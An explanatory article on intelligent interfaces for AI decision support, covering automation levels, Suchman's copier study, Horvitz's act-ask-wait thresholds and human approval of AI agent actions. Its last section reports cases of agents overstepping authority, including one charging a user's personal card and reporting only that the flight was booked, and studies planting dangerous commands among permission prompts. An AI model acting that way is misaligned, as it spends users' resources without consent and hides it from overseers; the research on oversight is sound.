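# Intelligent user interfaces for AI decision support

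## What an intelligent user interface is and where the human stands in the decision loop

An intelligent user interface is a user interface that uses artificial intelligence (AI), often with a model of the user or the task, to choose what to show, ask or do. For example, a midwife in an antenatal clinic opens a pregnant woman's record on a screen. The left side lists the woman's age, weight and history of diabetes. A panel on the right shows her risk of gestational diabetes, the kind that begins in pregnancy, as "high", with the two entries in her record that raised it most listed underneath. Below them, the panel shows a suggested next step, a glucose tolerance test within the week, with buttons to order the test or dismiss the suggestion.

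A conventional record system shows the same fields in the same places for every patient. Here a statistical model processes the fields first, and its output determines what the midwife sees next. For a woman at low risk, the screen suggests nothing. The display is also a decision support system, which is software that helps a person make a decision that formally remains theirs. The midwife decides whether to order the test, and the order carries her name. Many systems fit only one of the two terms. A phone keyboard that guesses the next word is an intelligent interface but supports no real decision, while a spreadsheet that calculates a fixed risk formula supports a decision without any AI. Researchers often call the overlap "AI-assisted decision-making". *Unpacking Human-AI Interaction in Safety-Critical Industries* (2023), a literature review, describes this as the use of AI to help people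 decide by providing, for example, analyses, recommendations or predictions.

### Tutors, agents and a paper clip

The earliest interfaces of this kind were probably intelligent tutoring systems, which researchers began building in the 1960s and 1970s. These programs kept a model of what a student seemed to know and chose hints or exercises to suit. In the early 1980s, expert systems, which apply rules taken from human specialists, brought this approach to other software. In 1982 Jeff Shrager and Tim Finin described one, WIZARD, that gave people unrequested advice as they used a computer.

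By the 1990s, researchers disagreed about how much an interface should do for its user. Some wanted interface agents, programs that watch what a user does and act on her behalf. Others preferred direct manipulation, in which the user operates visible objects herself, such as by dragging a file into a folder, and sees the effect at once. Pattie Maes argued for agents and Ben Shneiderman for direct manipulation, most prominently in a 1997 debate. Shneiderman objected that AI makes an interface less predictable, and he thought predictability essential to usability. Defenders of AI replied that ordinary software was already too complex to predict. Hardly anyone can say beforehand where a word processor will put an inserted picture, and in programs that complex it may be enough for the behaviour to be reasonable.

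Microsoft's Office Assistant, best known as the animated paper clip Clippy, hurt the case for interface agents by offering help people had not asked for while they were trying to write. It became the standard example of AI forced on the public too early. Clippy is rather weak evidence against intelligent interfaces in general, since users also disliked early window systems before they came to like later versions. It did expose a problem of timing, and in 1999 Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research proposed a set of principles to address it.

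Shneiderman's complaint still applies. Eiband, Buschek and Hussmann (2021), in *How to Support Users in Understanding Intelligent Systems?*, start from the observation that such systems break two old rules of interface design, that output should be predictable and errors should be easy to correct. The clinic screen breaks both. The midwife cannot tell from the record which label will appear, and she can dismiss a wrong suggestion but cannot fix what produced it. Eiband and colleagues adopt a definition from Singh (1994) that fits this difficulty: a system is intelligent if people need to attribute things like beliefs and intentions to it in order to understand or predict its behaviour.

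### What researchers mean by "intelligent"

Singh's definition is one of many. In 1997, Stephanidis and colleagues characterised intelligent interfaces by their ability to decide at run time what to communicate, when, why and how. Wahlster and Maybury define an intelligent interface as one that aims to make interaction more efficient, effective and natural by reasoning and acting on models of the user, the task and the discourse.

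In *What is “Intelligent” in Intelligent User Interfaces?*, written for the 25th Intelligent User Interfaces conference, Völkel, Schneegass and colleagues (2020) examined how researchers had used the word "intelligent". They collected all 1,804 sentences containing the word or a relative of it from the conference's 1,111 full and short papers from 1993 to 2019. They coded each sentence by hand for what the writer was calling intelligent, how else the writer described it, and what it did.

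Fewer than half of the papers, 504, used the word "intelligent". They applied it to 522 different things, 81% of which appeared only once. The most common was "user interface" (210 papers), followed by "system" (115), "agent" (61) and "assistant" (28). The word most often paired with "intelligent" was "autonomous" (53 papers, counting "automatic" and "automated"), then "adaptive" (28) and "interactive" (20). The action most often attributed to the intelligent thing was assisting, aiding or helping users (93 papers). Völkel and colleagues conclude that adaptation, automation and interaction form the most coherent core of the idea. They also found the dispute of the 1990s still visible in the vocabulary, since writers tended to call agents and assistants autonomous, and interfaces and systems adaptive and interactive.

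The method captures how specialists use the word "intelligent" more than any theory behind it. It covers single sentences, so it misses definitions that span several, and it leaves out "smart" and the abbreviation "AI". Still, specialists have applied the word to more than five hundred things over 25 years, so it conveys little by itself. Calling the clinic screen intelligent doesn't specify how much of the midwife's decision it takes over.

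### The decision loop, stage by stage

A decision of this sort is a loop of noticing, interpreting, choosing, acting and checking the result. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) distinguished four stages of such a loop that a designer can automate: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision, and carrying out the action. Each stage can run anywhere from fully manual to fully automatic, independently of the others. In their view, the choice of how much to automate each stage matters because automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it.

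On the clinic screen, acquisition is the step that fetches age, weight and history from the record. The software does this faster than the midwife could by leafing through the file, but it also limits the model to what has been recorded. If the woman mentions that her sister had diabetes in pregnancy and nobody types it in, the model doesn't receive that information.

Analysis turns the fields into the label "high". A threshold in the model separates high from low, so a woman just above it gets the same label as a woman far above it. Decision selection is the move from the label to the glucose tolerance test. It involves considerations that the risk estimate leaves out, such as the time and worry the test would cause the patient and what the clinic could do with the result. Action implementation is the order itself. In the present design, the midwife must click to place the order, but a different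 design could book the test and notify her.

After the four stages, the loop has one more step, in which someone compares the returned test result with the label. Unless the interface shows the midwife that comparison, she has little chance of learning when to trust the label.

The terms "in", "on" and "out of" the loop are more exact when they describe a person's place at each stage of a system, rather than in the whole system as is common. Her place depends on what she can see and change at that stage. The midwife is in the loop if she must see the stage's output and accept, change or reject it before it goes further. She is on the loop if the software proceeds by itself while she can watch and step in. She is out of the loop if the stage runs without her seeing it, or if she sees it but can change nothing. A ten-step scale that Sheridan had earlier drawn up with William Verplank has similar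 boundaries: at one step the computer acts only if the person approves, at the next it gives her a limited time to veto, and at the top it ignores her.

By this test, the midwife is in the loop for ordering, because nothing happens until she clicks. She is out of the loop at acquisition, because the display does not show which parts of the record it left out. She is better informed at analysis, where she can read the label and two of the reasons for it, but she is still out of the loop because she cannot change either. If the clinic switched to automatic booking with an hour to cancel, she would be on the loop for the action. A hospital can therefore truthfully report that it keeps a human in the loop even when that person controls only the last step, which matters wherever the law requires human oversight.

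Machine-learning researchers use "human in the loop" in a different sense. *A Two-Phase Visualization System for Continuous Human-AI Collaboration in Sequelae Analysis* (2024) distinguishes AI-assisted decision-making, where the AI suggests and the human makes the final decision, from human-in-the-loop work, where human input improves the AI. If the midwife marks a label as wrong and the developers retrain the model on her correction, she is in the loop in this sense, but that doesn't necessarily mean she had any more say in decisions about the patient in front of her.

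### Who speaks first

The stages describe which work the machine does, but not the order in which the midwife and the machine contribute. That order can differ a great deal between two screens with identical models. Gomez and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI collaboration is not very collaborative yet*, reviewed how researchers had arranged it in experiments. They searched five databases for studies from 2013 to June 2023, got 3,770 results, and kept 105 articles in which people made complete decisions with AI help on a screen. Some articles tested several arrangements, so the reviewers coded 131 sequences of interaction and sorted them into seven patterns. The counts below add up to more than 131 because one sequence can combine patterns.

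| Pattern | What it would look like in the clinic | Sequences |
|---|---|---|
| AI-first assistance | The record and the suggested test appear together | 67 |
| AI-follow assistance | The midwife enters her own judgement, then sees the suggestion | 28 |
| Request-driven assistance | The suggestion or its explanation appears when she asks | 25 |
| Secondary assistance | She sees the risk label and no suggested test | 16 |
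| User-guided adjustment | She changes an input or corrects an output, and the AI's answer updates or developers use the correction later | 9 |
| Delegation | She hands the case to the AI, or the AI hands it to her | 9 |
| AI-guided dialogue | The AI asks her for details in turn, then gives its suggestion | 6 |

AI-first assistance appeared in just over half of the sequences. Together with AI-follow assistance, it makes up what can be called second-opinion design, in which the interface gives a complete recommendation for the person to accept or reject. Most of these sequences supplemented the recommendation with, for example, an explanation or a confidence value (81% of the AI-first sequences and 68% of the AI-follow ones). The more interactive patterns were rare, and even the request-driven count slightly overstates how interactive the interfaces were. In 14 of the 25 request-driven sequences,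 the user could ask for the AI's solution, but asking was optional in only three of them. In the others, the user had to ask to proceed.

Gomez and colleagues attribute the popularity of AI-first designs to convenience, since these designs make it simple to show what happens when AI is added to a task. However, the person sees the AI's answer before thinking about the case, so she may follow or dismiss it without much reflection, and the experimenter has no record of what she would have decided alone. There is also a risk of anchoring, the tendency for later judgements to be biased towards the first piece of information.

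Asking for the person's judgement first gives the experimenter that record and may reduce anchoring on the AI's advice. But the reviewers cite an experiment by Fogliato and colleagues (2022) in which participants rarely revised a provisional diagnosis after the AI disagreed with it. People may anchor on their own first judgement instead, so a designer who changes the order to reduce one bias should expect to introduce another.

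Secondary assistance is the pattern closest to the clinic screen without its lower half. In a study by Du and colleagues (2022), healthcare professionals saw a patient's features, a low or high risk of gestational diabetes and an explanation, and had to decide for themselves how to use this information. Adding a suggested test would turn that display into AI-first assistance. Gomez and colleagues think secondary assistance can avoid anchoring, and note that 11 of its 16 sequences involved tasks that needed expertise. The claim about anchoring seems too generous, because whether a risk label is secondary depends on what is being decided. If the midwife is deciding whether a woman is at high risk, the label is already an answer.

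These are counts of experiments, not of the software people use at work. Of the 108 decision tasks in the review, 60 had non-expert users, and 39 of the 105 articles used a simulated AI or a hidden human playing its part. The search also closed in June 2023, about seven months after the release of ChatGPT, so the six dialogue sequences are a poor guide to how common conversation with an AI has become since. Like many interfaces, most of the studies left out the last step of the loop. They ended once participants had decided, without exposing them to the full consequences of their choices.

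### Following the advice, and whether it helps

Whatever the pattern, the midwife still either orders the test or doesn't. Four terms describe how people use an AI's advice and how well the two perform together. Reliance means acting on the AI's advice, whereas trust is an attitude toward it. A midwife who distrusts the panel but orders every test it suggests, to be safe, relies on it completely. Over-reliance is following wrong advice, and under-reliance is rejecting correct advice. Complementary performance means that the person and AI together achieve a better result than either does alone.

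Complementary performance is easy to claim on too little evidence. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) distinguishes it from augmentation, in which AI assistance improves human decisions, and from impairment, in which assistance makes them worse. It reserves "automation" for cases where the AI should replace the human decision. Suppose midwives alone judge 70 of 100 cases correctly, the model alone gets 85 right, and midwives using the model get 80 right. The model has augmented the midwives, but the clinic would have done better on this measure by letting the model decide. A trial that compared midwives with and without the model, but never scored the model alone, would show that assistance added ten correct decisions without revealing that the model alone would have made five more.

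## How people reason in a real situation and why it is hard to model

In that example, the midwife and the model are scored as if they had the same information about each case, but in the clinic they rarely do. The model has only the fields of the record, while the midwife can also see the woman in front of her, has heard the remark about the sister, and has some idea of how long the laboratory is taking this week. Much of her reasoning is situated, meaning that she works it out during the task from the circumstances, people and tools around her rather than following a prior plan. The classic study of the problems this causes for systems built around a plan is about a photocopier.

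### The copier and its help system

In the early 1980s, Xerox had copiers with more functions than its customers could use. Duguid (2013) explains in *On rereading* that this was a problem because customers who could manage only three or four functions would find the same ones on a competitor's machine. Longer instructions risked overwhelming people, and according to one story, somebody proposed a second set of instructions to explain the first. Xerox tried to build the explanations into the machine as an "expert help system".

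Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist at the company's Palo Alto Research Center, had already spent about 20 hours in offices watching newcomers struggle with the same copier and its written instructions. She was as confused as they were and decided she needed video. For *Plans and Situated Actions* (1985), the thesis behind her 1987 book of that name, she filmed people using the copier with the help system for the first time. Some worked in pairs, so they told each other what they thought was going on.

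The user first answered questions about her originals and the copies she wanted. Her answers determined the job, and the job determined the plan, which the program stored as a series of steps. Each step had requirements, such as a closed document cover. The program started from the last step, worked back to the earliest one still outstanding, and displayed the instruction for it. The final instruction on each display was for an action that the machine's sensors could detect, and that action brought up the next display. The designers assumed that a user who was following the instructions was carrying out the plan.

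This worked better than a fixed sequence would have. When two users repeated a job at a reduced size, their document was still on the glass under a closed cover, so the program skipped three instructions and offered the start button, as one of the users had predicted. But the sensors could not detect whether a document was on the glass, so the program used the closed cover as a sign that one was there.

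The machine could detect covers opening and closing, paper going into the feeder or coming out, and selections on the display. It could not detect what the users said, where they looked, or what was on the page. To compare the users' view with the machine's, Suchman transcribed the films in four columns: what users did that the machine could not detect, what they did that it could, what the machine did that users could see, and the designers' reason for it. The table below condenses one episode. Two users wanted four copies of a three-page document. They apparently expected to copy one page at a time, as on older machines, but this copier needed all the pages in the feeder at once.

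| What the users did and said | What the sensors registered | What the machine did |
|---|---|---|
| Put in the first page alone | A document in the feeder | Displayed the start button |
| Selected start | Start | Made four copies, then displayed an instruction to remove the original |
| Asked "So it made four of the first?" and took out page one | An empty feeder | Displayed an instruction to remove the copies |
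| Put in page two | A document in the feeder | Went back to the instruction to remove the original |
| Took this as something they had already done, and waited | Nothing new | Nothing new |

Suchman calls this a garden path. The first mistake met the sensors' conditions for moving on, so the next display appeared and seemed to confirm that the users were right. Anyone who knew the machine would have caught the problem on hearing the question about "the first", which implies that there are more pages. The instructions on the display called for all the pages, but nothing suggests that the users read them, and people who think they know what to do tend to skip instructions.

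Another pair had the opposite problem, a false alarm. They wanted five two-sided copies of a bound document, which requires first making one loose master copy. When a single copy came out, they concluded that something had failed and tried to fix it, looking to the display for a remedy. The display showed the next step of the procedure, because the machine was in exactly the state the plan called for.

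Several users also closed a whole hinged assembly when the instruction referred to a small cover inside it. This undid an earlier step, so the program displayed the instruction for opening the assembly again. The users thought it was a new instruction and took it as a sign of success. Some recovered by rereading the display and finding the right cover. But users had to correct their mistakes themselves, and in the garden path case they had no sign that anything was wrong until long after the mistake.

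People also misunderstand one another, but conversation gives them ways to catch it. Suchman cites a doctor who asks a patient about palpitations. The patient says no, and adds that his feet don't hurt but sometimes swell. The "no" formally answers the question, but the doctor can tell from the rest of the reply that the patient doesn't know the word, and explains it. A system that registered only the "no" would have gone on to its next question, and the copier always had this limitation.

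The films show how such misunderstandings arise but give little evidence of how common they are. All the users were beginners on one machine, doing tasks that Suchman chose because newcomers had trouble with them.

### What Suchman claimed about plans

Suchman argues that plans are resources for action, but that they "neither determine the actual course of situated action, nor adequately reconstruct it". When people explain afterwards what they did, they tend to give an account that fits the plan and leaves out the improvising. People often overstate Suchman's argument, as if she thought that people act without plans.

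She compares a plan to a map. A mapmaker can omit most of the terrain because the traveller will see it, and the map is useful only if the traveller can match it to the terrain. The instruction "Order a glucose tolerance test within the week" works the same way. The midwife can find out which day the woman is free, and an instruction that tried to list every such circumstance would never end. A plan's vagueness is therefore an advantage to someone who is in the situation, but a defect when a program has the plan and little else.

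In a later summary that is no more extreme, quoted in Women of IxD's *Challenging the Assumptions of Technology as an Automator*, Suchman says that people make plans and refer to them along the way, but must actively work out how to apply them to the circumstances. How far a plan determines what people do also varies with the kind of work. Schmidt, a researcher on cooperative work who acknowledges his debt to Suchman, disputes some of her propositions and warns against unwarranted generalisations. Under his distinction between maps and scripts, a protocol that fixes a drug dose by body weight is close to a script, and it leaves a nurse much less to work out than a general care plan does.

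### Recognising a case and testing one option

Suchman's users were beginners, who might be expected to improvise, but experts also compare and plan less than one might think. In the 1980s the psychologist Gary Klein asked fire commanders how they had made difficult decisions and found that they seldom weighed a list of options. His recognition-primed decision model describes what they reported doing.

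A commander recognises the fire as a familiar type. She then knows which signs to watch for, what to expect next, which goals are realistic and what course of action is usual. If there is time, she imagines carrying out that one action. She goes ahead if it seems to work, adjusts it if it nearly works, and considers another only if it fails. If events then go against her expectations, she reconsiders what type of fire it is.

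Suppose an interface ranks five treatments by predicted benefit. This suits a clinician who plans to compare all five, but an expert like those Klein describes already has one in mind. If her choice is ranked first, the list confirms it and adds little else. If it is ranked fourth, finding out why means evaluating three options she had not considered, and she may not have time. *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* (Sivaraman, Tong et al., 2026) suggests that expert habits like these may explain why recommendations often fail to influence experts, especially when the advice comes after they have formed a judgement.

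The model implies that she would get more from information about the recognition itself, such as a feature of this patient that doesn't fit the usual type. She might also want help with the imagined test, such as an estimate of what will happen if she takes the action she already has in mind. Sivaraman and colleagues tried both kinds of cue with physicians treating sepsis.

Ranked lists can still be useful. A commander who misrecognises a fire will test the wrong option, and a list might be the only thing that shows her another. A list might also help trainees, who have few past cases to draw on. A decision that can take days, like the midwife's, leaves time for the slower method that medical teachers often present as ideal, in which the clinician forms a few hypotheses and gathers information to rule them out. Suchman's argument also points to a weakness in Klein's evidence. Klein's commanders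 described their decisions afterwards, and such accounts are tidier than the action was.

### Can a program represent the situation?

Klein's model consists of patterns, expectations and imagined outcomes, all of which a programmer could try to write down. Researchers disputed in the journal *Cognitive Science* whether that approach could ever capture situated action. In *Situated Action*, Vera and Simon (1993) interpreted Suchman and like-minded researchers as claiming that symbolic models cannot explain how people deal with the world, that such models cannot handle fast interaction with changing surroundings, and that planning and representation are irrelevant to everyday activity.

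They rejected all of this, arguing that existing symbolic programs already performed well in complex environments under time pressure, and that the systems the other side offered as alternatives were themselves symbolic. As Fourati, Schütze and colleagues (2026) recall in *The Boundaries of Automation*, Herbert Simon had argued in the 1950s that people settle for an option that is good enough, by a standard that shifts as they learn what is attainable. He thought that symbols could describe this behavior too.

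The copier is some evidence for his view. Its program used only symbols to check the machine's state and choose the next instruction. When the sensors picked up the right state, the program adapted so smoothly that users didn't notice.

Suchman replied in the same issue, in *Response to Vera and Simon's situated action* (1993). The editors who reprinted part of her *Plans and Situated Actions* (1987) in an anthology cite that reply and say she treats plans as resources for situated actions rather than controllers of them. If so, Vera and Simon were partly refuting a claim she had not made, that plans are irrelevant.

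Clancey (1993) went further in a reply also titled *Situated Action*, calling it a category error to equate processes in the brain with the symbols that people create. A designer can leave that question open. *Situated cognition*, a later assessment of the dispute, concludes that Vera and Simon rebutted many of the claims but overlooked an important reading of the situated arguments.

The two sides are easier to reconcile than the tone of the exchange suggests. Vera and Simon establish that responding flexibly to one's surroundings doesn't prove that symbols are absent, so the copier study can't rule out a better program. But they don't tell the designer which features of a particular clinic in a given week that program should represent, so someone still has to decide.

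Suchman shows that a presumed plan and a few traces of behaviour can be too little to tell what a person is doing. She also argues, more strongly, that nobody can write down all the background to a statement, because each assumption brings in others. That seems right, but a system can be useful without the complete background. People don't have it either, and they manage because they can notice and repair gaps, so the ability to repair gaps is a better design goal than completeness.

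### What richer sensing and language models change

A copier built today could have a camera that counts pages and a language model that processes speech. If a user asked, "So it made four of the first?", the copier could explain that all the pages go in together, which would end the misunderstanding. Suchman anticipated a simpler fix, a sensor test for more than one page, but argued that it would only be an alternative to learning what users intend from their talk. Her argument is weaker against a system that processes the talk itself.

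Her diagnosis also suggests that language models do more than expand what the machine can detect. She traced the failures partly to the lack of a shared way to notice and repair trouble, and a language model can ask a question, rephrase an instruction and take a correction. Research that she cites had pointed the same way. Julie Burke compared ways of instructing people to assemble a toy water pump, and found that whether the instruction was interactive mattered more than whether it was spoken or written.

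A system with more evidence must still infer what the user is trying to do, and a mistake in a fluent answer may be harder to notice than a display that keeps repeating itself. Suchman describes an experiment in which the sociologist Harold Garfinkel had students ask a counsellor in another room yes-or-no questions about their personal problems. The counsellor's answers were random, but the students found advice in them and explained contradictions by assuming that the counsellor had learned more or had some deeper purpose. Because people so readily find sense in answers, they can easily have a satisfying conversation with a system that has misunderstood them.

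The user may also not yet have a definite goal to detect. Fourati and colleagues argue that in some tasks, people work out what counts as success only as they react to drafts, options and explanations. In their example, someone means to weigh quality and cost equally, sees that the available options hardly differ in cost, and then cares mostly about quality. They conclude that people would still have a role in such tasks however capable AI became.

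A good enough model of the person might predict her reaction to the alternatives for small shifts like this one, but she would still have to endorse the result for it to be her goal. The argument is conceptual, and it fits writing or design better than a blood test with an agreed threshold.

Today's technology could therefore remove much of the problem for the copier's users. It helps the midwife with whatever someone says aloud or types, but much of what she relies on is neither spoken nor typed.

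### Five difficulties for the designer

Anyone designing an interface for work like hers faces the following difficulties, which better models reduce to different degrees.

- The system has only traces of the situation. Different actions can leave the same trace, as a single page and a whole document did in the copier's feeder. For example, the log of a dismissed suggestion looks the same whether the midwife disagreed with it or had already ordered the test by telephone.

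- Goals change during the task. One pair of copier users made a loose master copy of their bound document, found the pages of their copies out of order, and started again. They left the job description at "bound", which still fitted their overall aim, so the machine displayed instructions for making the master copy all over again. They got out only by telling it that the document was no longer bound. In the clinic, a midwife may open the record to decide about a test and soon be trying mainly to calm a frightened woman.

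- Relevant knowledge is local or unspoken. In an earlier study of office work, Suchman (1983) treated the incompleteness of written procedures as a fact that no rewriting will cure, because staff find out what a procedure means by applying it to actual cases. For example, everyone at the clinic may know that the Thursday courier runs late, and avoid sending urgent samples that day, without anyone having written it down.

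- The decision is spread over several people. A model of "the user" then covers only part of the reasoning, as it would in an emergency dispatch room where one person takes the call and another sends the ambulance. In the clinic, the midwife orders the test, a doctor interprets it, and the woman decides whether to turn up.

- Acting is itself a way to find out. Two of the copier's users could make sense of an instruction about a latch only once they had pushed it and the lid began to open. Suchman argues that people often discover what is possible, and even what they want, by doing something first. An interface that treats every action as the result of a settled intention will misread them. For example, a midwife may repeat a blood pressure reading just to see whether the first one was a fluke.

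## When the interface should act, ask or stay silent

An interface has to choose whether to act, ask or stay silent even when it may have misread a person's goal, and silence has drawbacks too. Suppose a woman opens an email that ends, "Could we meet tomorrow at three?" Her software could open the calendar with the appointment filled in, ask whether she wants that, or do nothing. Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999) gives a rule for choosing. "Mixed initiative" means that either the person or the system can start, steer or stop a step of the work. Horvitz demonstrated the rule with LookOut, an assistant for Microsoft's Outlook email and calendar program.

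### How LookOut estimated what the user wanted

When the user opened a message, a text classifier processed its header, subject and body, then estimated the probability that the user wanted to look at the calendar or schedule something. This probability is written p(G|E), where G is the user's goal and E is the evidence, in this case the text of the message. Horvitz's team had trained the classifier on about 1,000 messages, half relevant to the calendar and half not.

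If LookOut acted, it searched the text for a date and time, opened the calendar and filled in as much of an appointment as it could. The user could edit the appointment before saving it. If LookOut found no exact time, it displayed the most relevant day, week or month instead of guessing. This follows one of Horvitz's twelve principles, that a system should do less, but do it correctly, when it is uncertain. Other principles are to provide easy ways to start and dismiss the service and to consider what the user is busy with.

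LookOut needed a separate model for timing its offers, because even an offer the user wants is a nuisance if it interrupts her reading. Horvitz's team recorded how long several people spent on a message before they opened the calendar by hand. The delay grew with the length of the message and then levelled off, so LookOut could wait about as long as the reading would take.

In *AI as Design Material*, a set of teaching slides from 2026, Mutlu writes that LookOut never became a product and rephrases the rule as "act, ask, or wait". Mutlu finds the same pattern in Google Maps, which reroutes drivers around a closed road, asks whether they want a route that saves five minutes, and otherwise displays the traffic.

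### From a probability to a decision

A 60% chance that the user wants an appointment doesn't settle what to do, because that also depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. Horvitz considers four outcomes: the system acts or doesn't, and the user has the goal or doesn't. Each gets a utility, a number from 0 to 1 for how good it is for the user. With p short for p(G|E), A for acting and ¬ for "not", the expected utilities are:

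Acting: p × u(A,G) + (1 − p) × u(A,¬G)

Staying silent: p × u(¬A,G) + (1 − p) × u(¬A,¬G)

The system should choose whichever is higher. The two are equal at a threshold that Horvitz calls p\*. Setting them equal and collecting terms gives:

p\* × [u(A,G) − u(¬A,G)] = (1 − p\*) × [u(¬A,¬G) − u(A,¬G)]

The bracket on the left is the benefit of acting when the user wants it, b, and the bracket on the right is the harm of acting when she doesn't, c. Solving for the threshold gives p\* = c / (b + c), and the system should act when p is above it. The threshold depends only on the ratio of harm to benefit. It is 0.5 if an unwanted action does as much harm as a wanted one does good, and 0.95 if it does 19 times as much.

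The following utilities are invented for illustration.

| What the system does | User wants an appointment | User doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Acts | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Asks | 0.85 | 0.8 |
| Stays silent | 0.4 | 1.0 |

Without the middle row, the benefit is 1.0 − 0.4 = 0.6 and the loss is 1.0 − 0.2 = 0.8, so the threshold is 0.8 / 1.4, or about 0.57.

Asking is slightly worse than acting if the user wants the appointment, since she has to answer a question first, but much better if she doesn't. The same algebra gives a threshold for each neighbouring pair of options. Asking becomes better than silence at 0.2 / (0.45 + 0.2), about 0.31, and acting becomes better than asking at 0.6 / (0.15 + 0.6), which is 0.80. So the system stays silent below 0.31, asks between 0.31 and 0.80, and acts above that.

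Now suppose the user is busy and resents questions, so that asking is worth only 0.6 if she wants the appointment and 0.5 if she doesn't. Asking is now better than silence only when the probability that she wants it is above 0.71, but acting is better than asking whenever that probability is above 0.43. Asking is therefore never the best choice, and the system returns to a single threshold of 0.57, acting above it and staying silent below it. At a probability of 0.6, where it would previously have asked her, it now opens the calendar without asking.

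That seems the wrong way to treat a busy person, and the error comes from the utilities. Horvitz notes that an unwanted action is also worse when the user is concentrating on something else. If its utility falls from 0.2 to 0, the threshold for acting rises to about 0.63, so the system stays silent at a probability of 0.6. A designer who lowers the utility of asking a busy user questions, but not the utility of unwanted actions, will build an interface that acts when it should stay silent.

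### Where the rule breaks down

Someone has to supply the utilities, and they are mostly guesses. LookOut came with default utilities, and users could change them or set the two thresholds directly. But raising the utility of an unneeded question from just 0.8 to 0.9 lowers the threshold for asking from 0.31 to 0.18, and few users could say which utility describes them better. In a clinic, an interruption affects the midwife while a missed test affects the patient, so setting the utilities also means weighing one person's interests against another's.

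The rule also works only for goals the designer has listed. LookOut's classifier could separate messages that called for the calendar from those that didn't, so someone who opened an email to forward it or to check the sender's tone counted only as not wanting the calendar. If Suchman is right that people often work out what they want by acting, the user may not have a settled goal to estimate when the message opens.

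A third problem is that the rule treats each message as a separate decision, although each prompt affects how the user treats the next one. Alert fatigue is the loss of attention that comes from seeing many warnings, most of them irrelevant. It is a familiar problem in hospitals, where prescribing software warns about allergies, doses and drug interactions. In the review *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, van der Sijs and colleagues (2006) found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of alerts. An override isn't necessarily a mistake, since the doctor may already know about the risk. But clinicians who get into the habit of dismissing alerts may also dismiss an important one.

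Such habits lower the value of asking in the worked example. An unneeded question was worth 0.8 on the assumption that the user reads it and declines. If she instead clicks "yes" without reading half the time, half of the unneeded questions end in an unwanted action, and their average value falls to 0.5. The asking band shrinks from 0.31–0.80 to about 0.53–0.67. If she clicks "yes" nine times in ten, the band disappears. A system that still used the original utilities would go on asking, but most of its questions would only delay the action.

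Like clinicians who dismiss alerts, the user in this example approves actions by habitually clicking the option that lets her get on with her work.

### When an AI agent asks for permission

The same problem arises with AI agents, which use tools to act on a person's behalf, such as by sending messages, deleting files or running commands. Many show an approval request before certain actions, which is Horvitz's option of asking. The goal G becomes "the user would permit this action". Reading a file does little harm if unwanted, so under the rule the agent would usually go ahead. Deleting the only copy of a file does so much harm if unwanted that the threshold for acting is close to 1, and the agent should ask.

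People seem to weigh similar factors. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), an interview and survey study of software practitioners, found that their permission decisions depended on the action's scope and risk, the task and the environment. They also cared whether they could undo the action. How closely they monitored the agent depended partly on time and fatigue.

But an agent needs permission as well as an accurate prediction of what the user wants. In *SPEAR*, Long and Chilton (2026) imagine an agent booking a flight to a conference. The company's payment account has expired, so the agent uses the traveller's personal card, saved on the booking page, and reports only that the flight is booked. The traveller wanted the flight, and the agent may have been quite sure of that, but she had never authorised it to choose who paid. A single probability that she wants the flight booked would not capture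 whether she has authorised the agent to charge her card.

SPEAR is a set of five principles for keeping an agent in line with its user during use, rather than training it once beforehand. Specification covers how the user and agent reach a shared understanding of the task. Process covers when the agent should act, ask, defer or pause. The card example belongs here because Long and Chilton argue that this choice should reflect the limits of the agent's authority as well as its uncertainty. Evaluation covers how the user can tell whether the result meets her constraints, which she can't learn from "your flight is confirmed".

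Adaptation concerns what an agent carries over from one task to the next. If the traveller lets the agent use her personal card once, a system that remembers this could turn a workaround into a habit. Recalibration concerns the user, such as whether her trust still matches what the agent can do. *SPEAR* is a position paper without an experiment, and three of its five principles come from earlier work. It usefully extends Horvitz's rule by treating authority as a separate question, but gives no formula for combining authority with probability.

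### How often people approve, and what they miss

The largest published figures come from Anthropic and concern its programming agent, Claude Code. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of permission prompts, and *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) later put the figure at 97%. Anthropic suspects that many users click through by reflex. The approval rate alone can't show this, because a careful reviewer would also approve 97% of requests if 97% of them were harmless. Testing whether people notice bad actions requires a study that plants some among the requests.

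Anthropic ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who did coding work in a specially built environment. They knew they were being evaluated but not what for. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one ordinary prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts.

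Two academic experiments used everyday tasks. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, had 80 volunteers judge 12 requests each, half of which broke a restriction the user had set. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated agent through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for.

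| Study | Who or what decided which actions needed approval | Unwanted actions among the requests | Share of those approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Ordinary permission prompts | One per session | 86% |
| Hossain and colleagues | Every request, with a short description | 6 of 12 | 55% |
| Yan | Every action | 7 of 18 | 40% |
| Yan | A model that let routine actions through | 7 of 10 | 46% |

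The rows aren't directly comparable, partly because "unwanted" means different things in them. Anthropic's planted commands were plainly dangerous, whereas Yan's figures measure how often people let an agent exceed its instructions, which isn't always a mistake. The most popular of Yan's seven actions was an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight. Of the 34 people who were asked to approve each action individually, 30 allowed the call, and some may have been glad of it. Only seven allowed a public post saying that the user was travelling.

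How common the bad actions are probably matters too. If half of all requests are bad, people soon learn to be suspicious. Anthropic's result is the more worrying one because its test had a single bad command among dozens of good ones, which is closer to ordinary use. However, its testers had none of their own files at stake, and people may be more careful on their own computers.

It is unclear how much fatigue contributes to these failures. The decline in Anthropic's study is consistent with fatigue, but in Yan's study, people who saw 10 prompts instead of 18 were no better at refusing the unwanted actions. Yan's result doesn't rule out fatigue, because sessions averaged about 11 minutes and may have been too short for it to develop. But it suggests that reducing the number of prompts isn't enough to make people read them.

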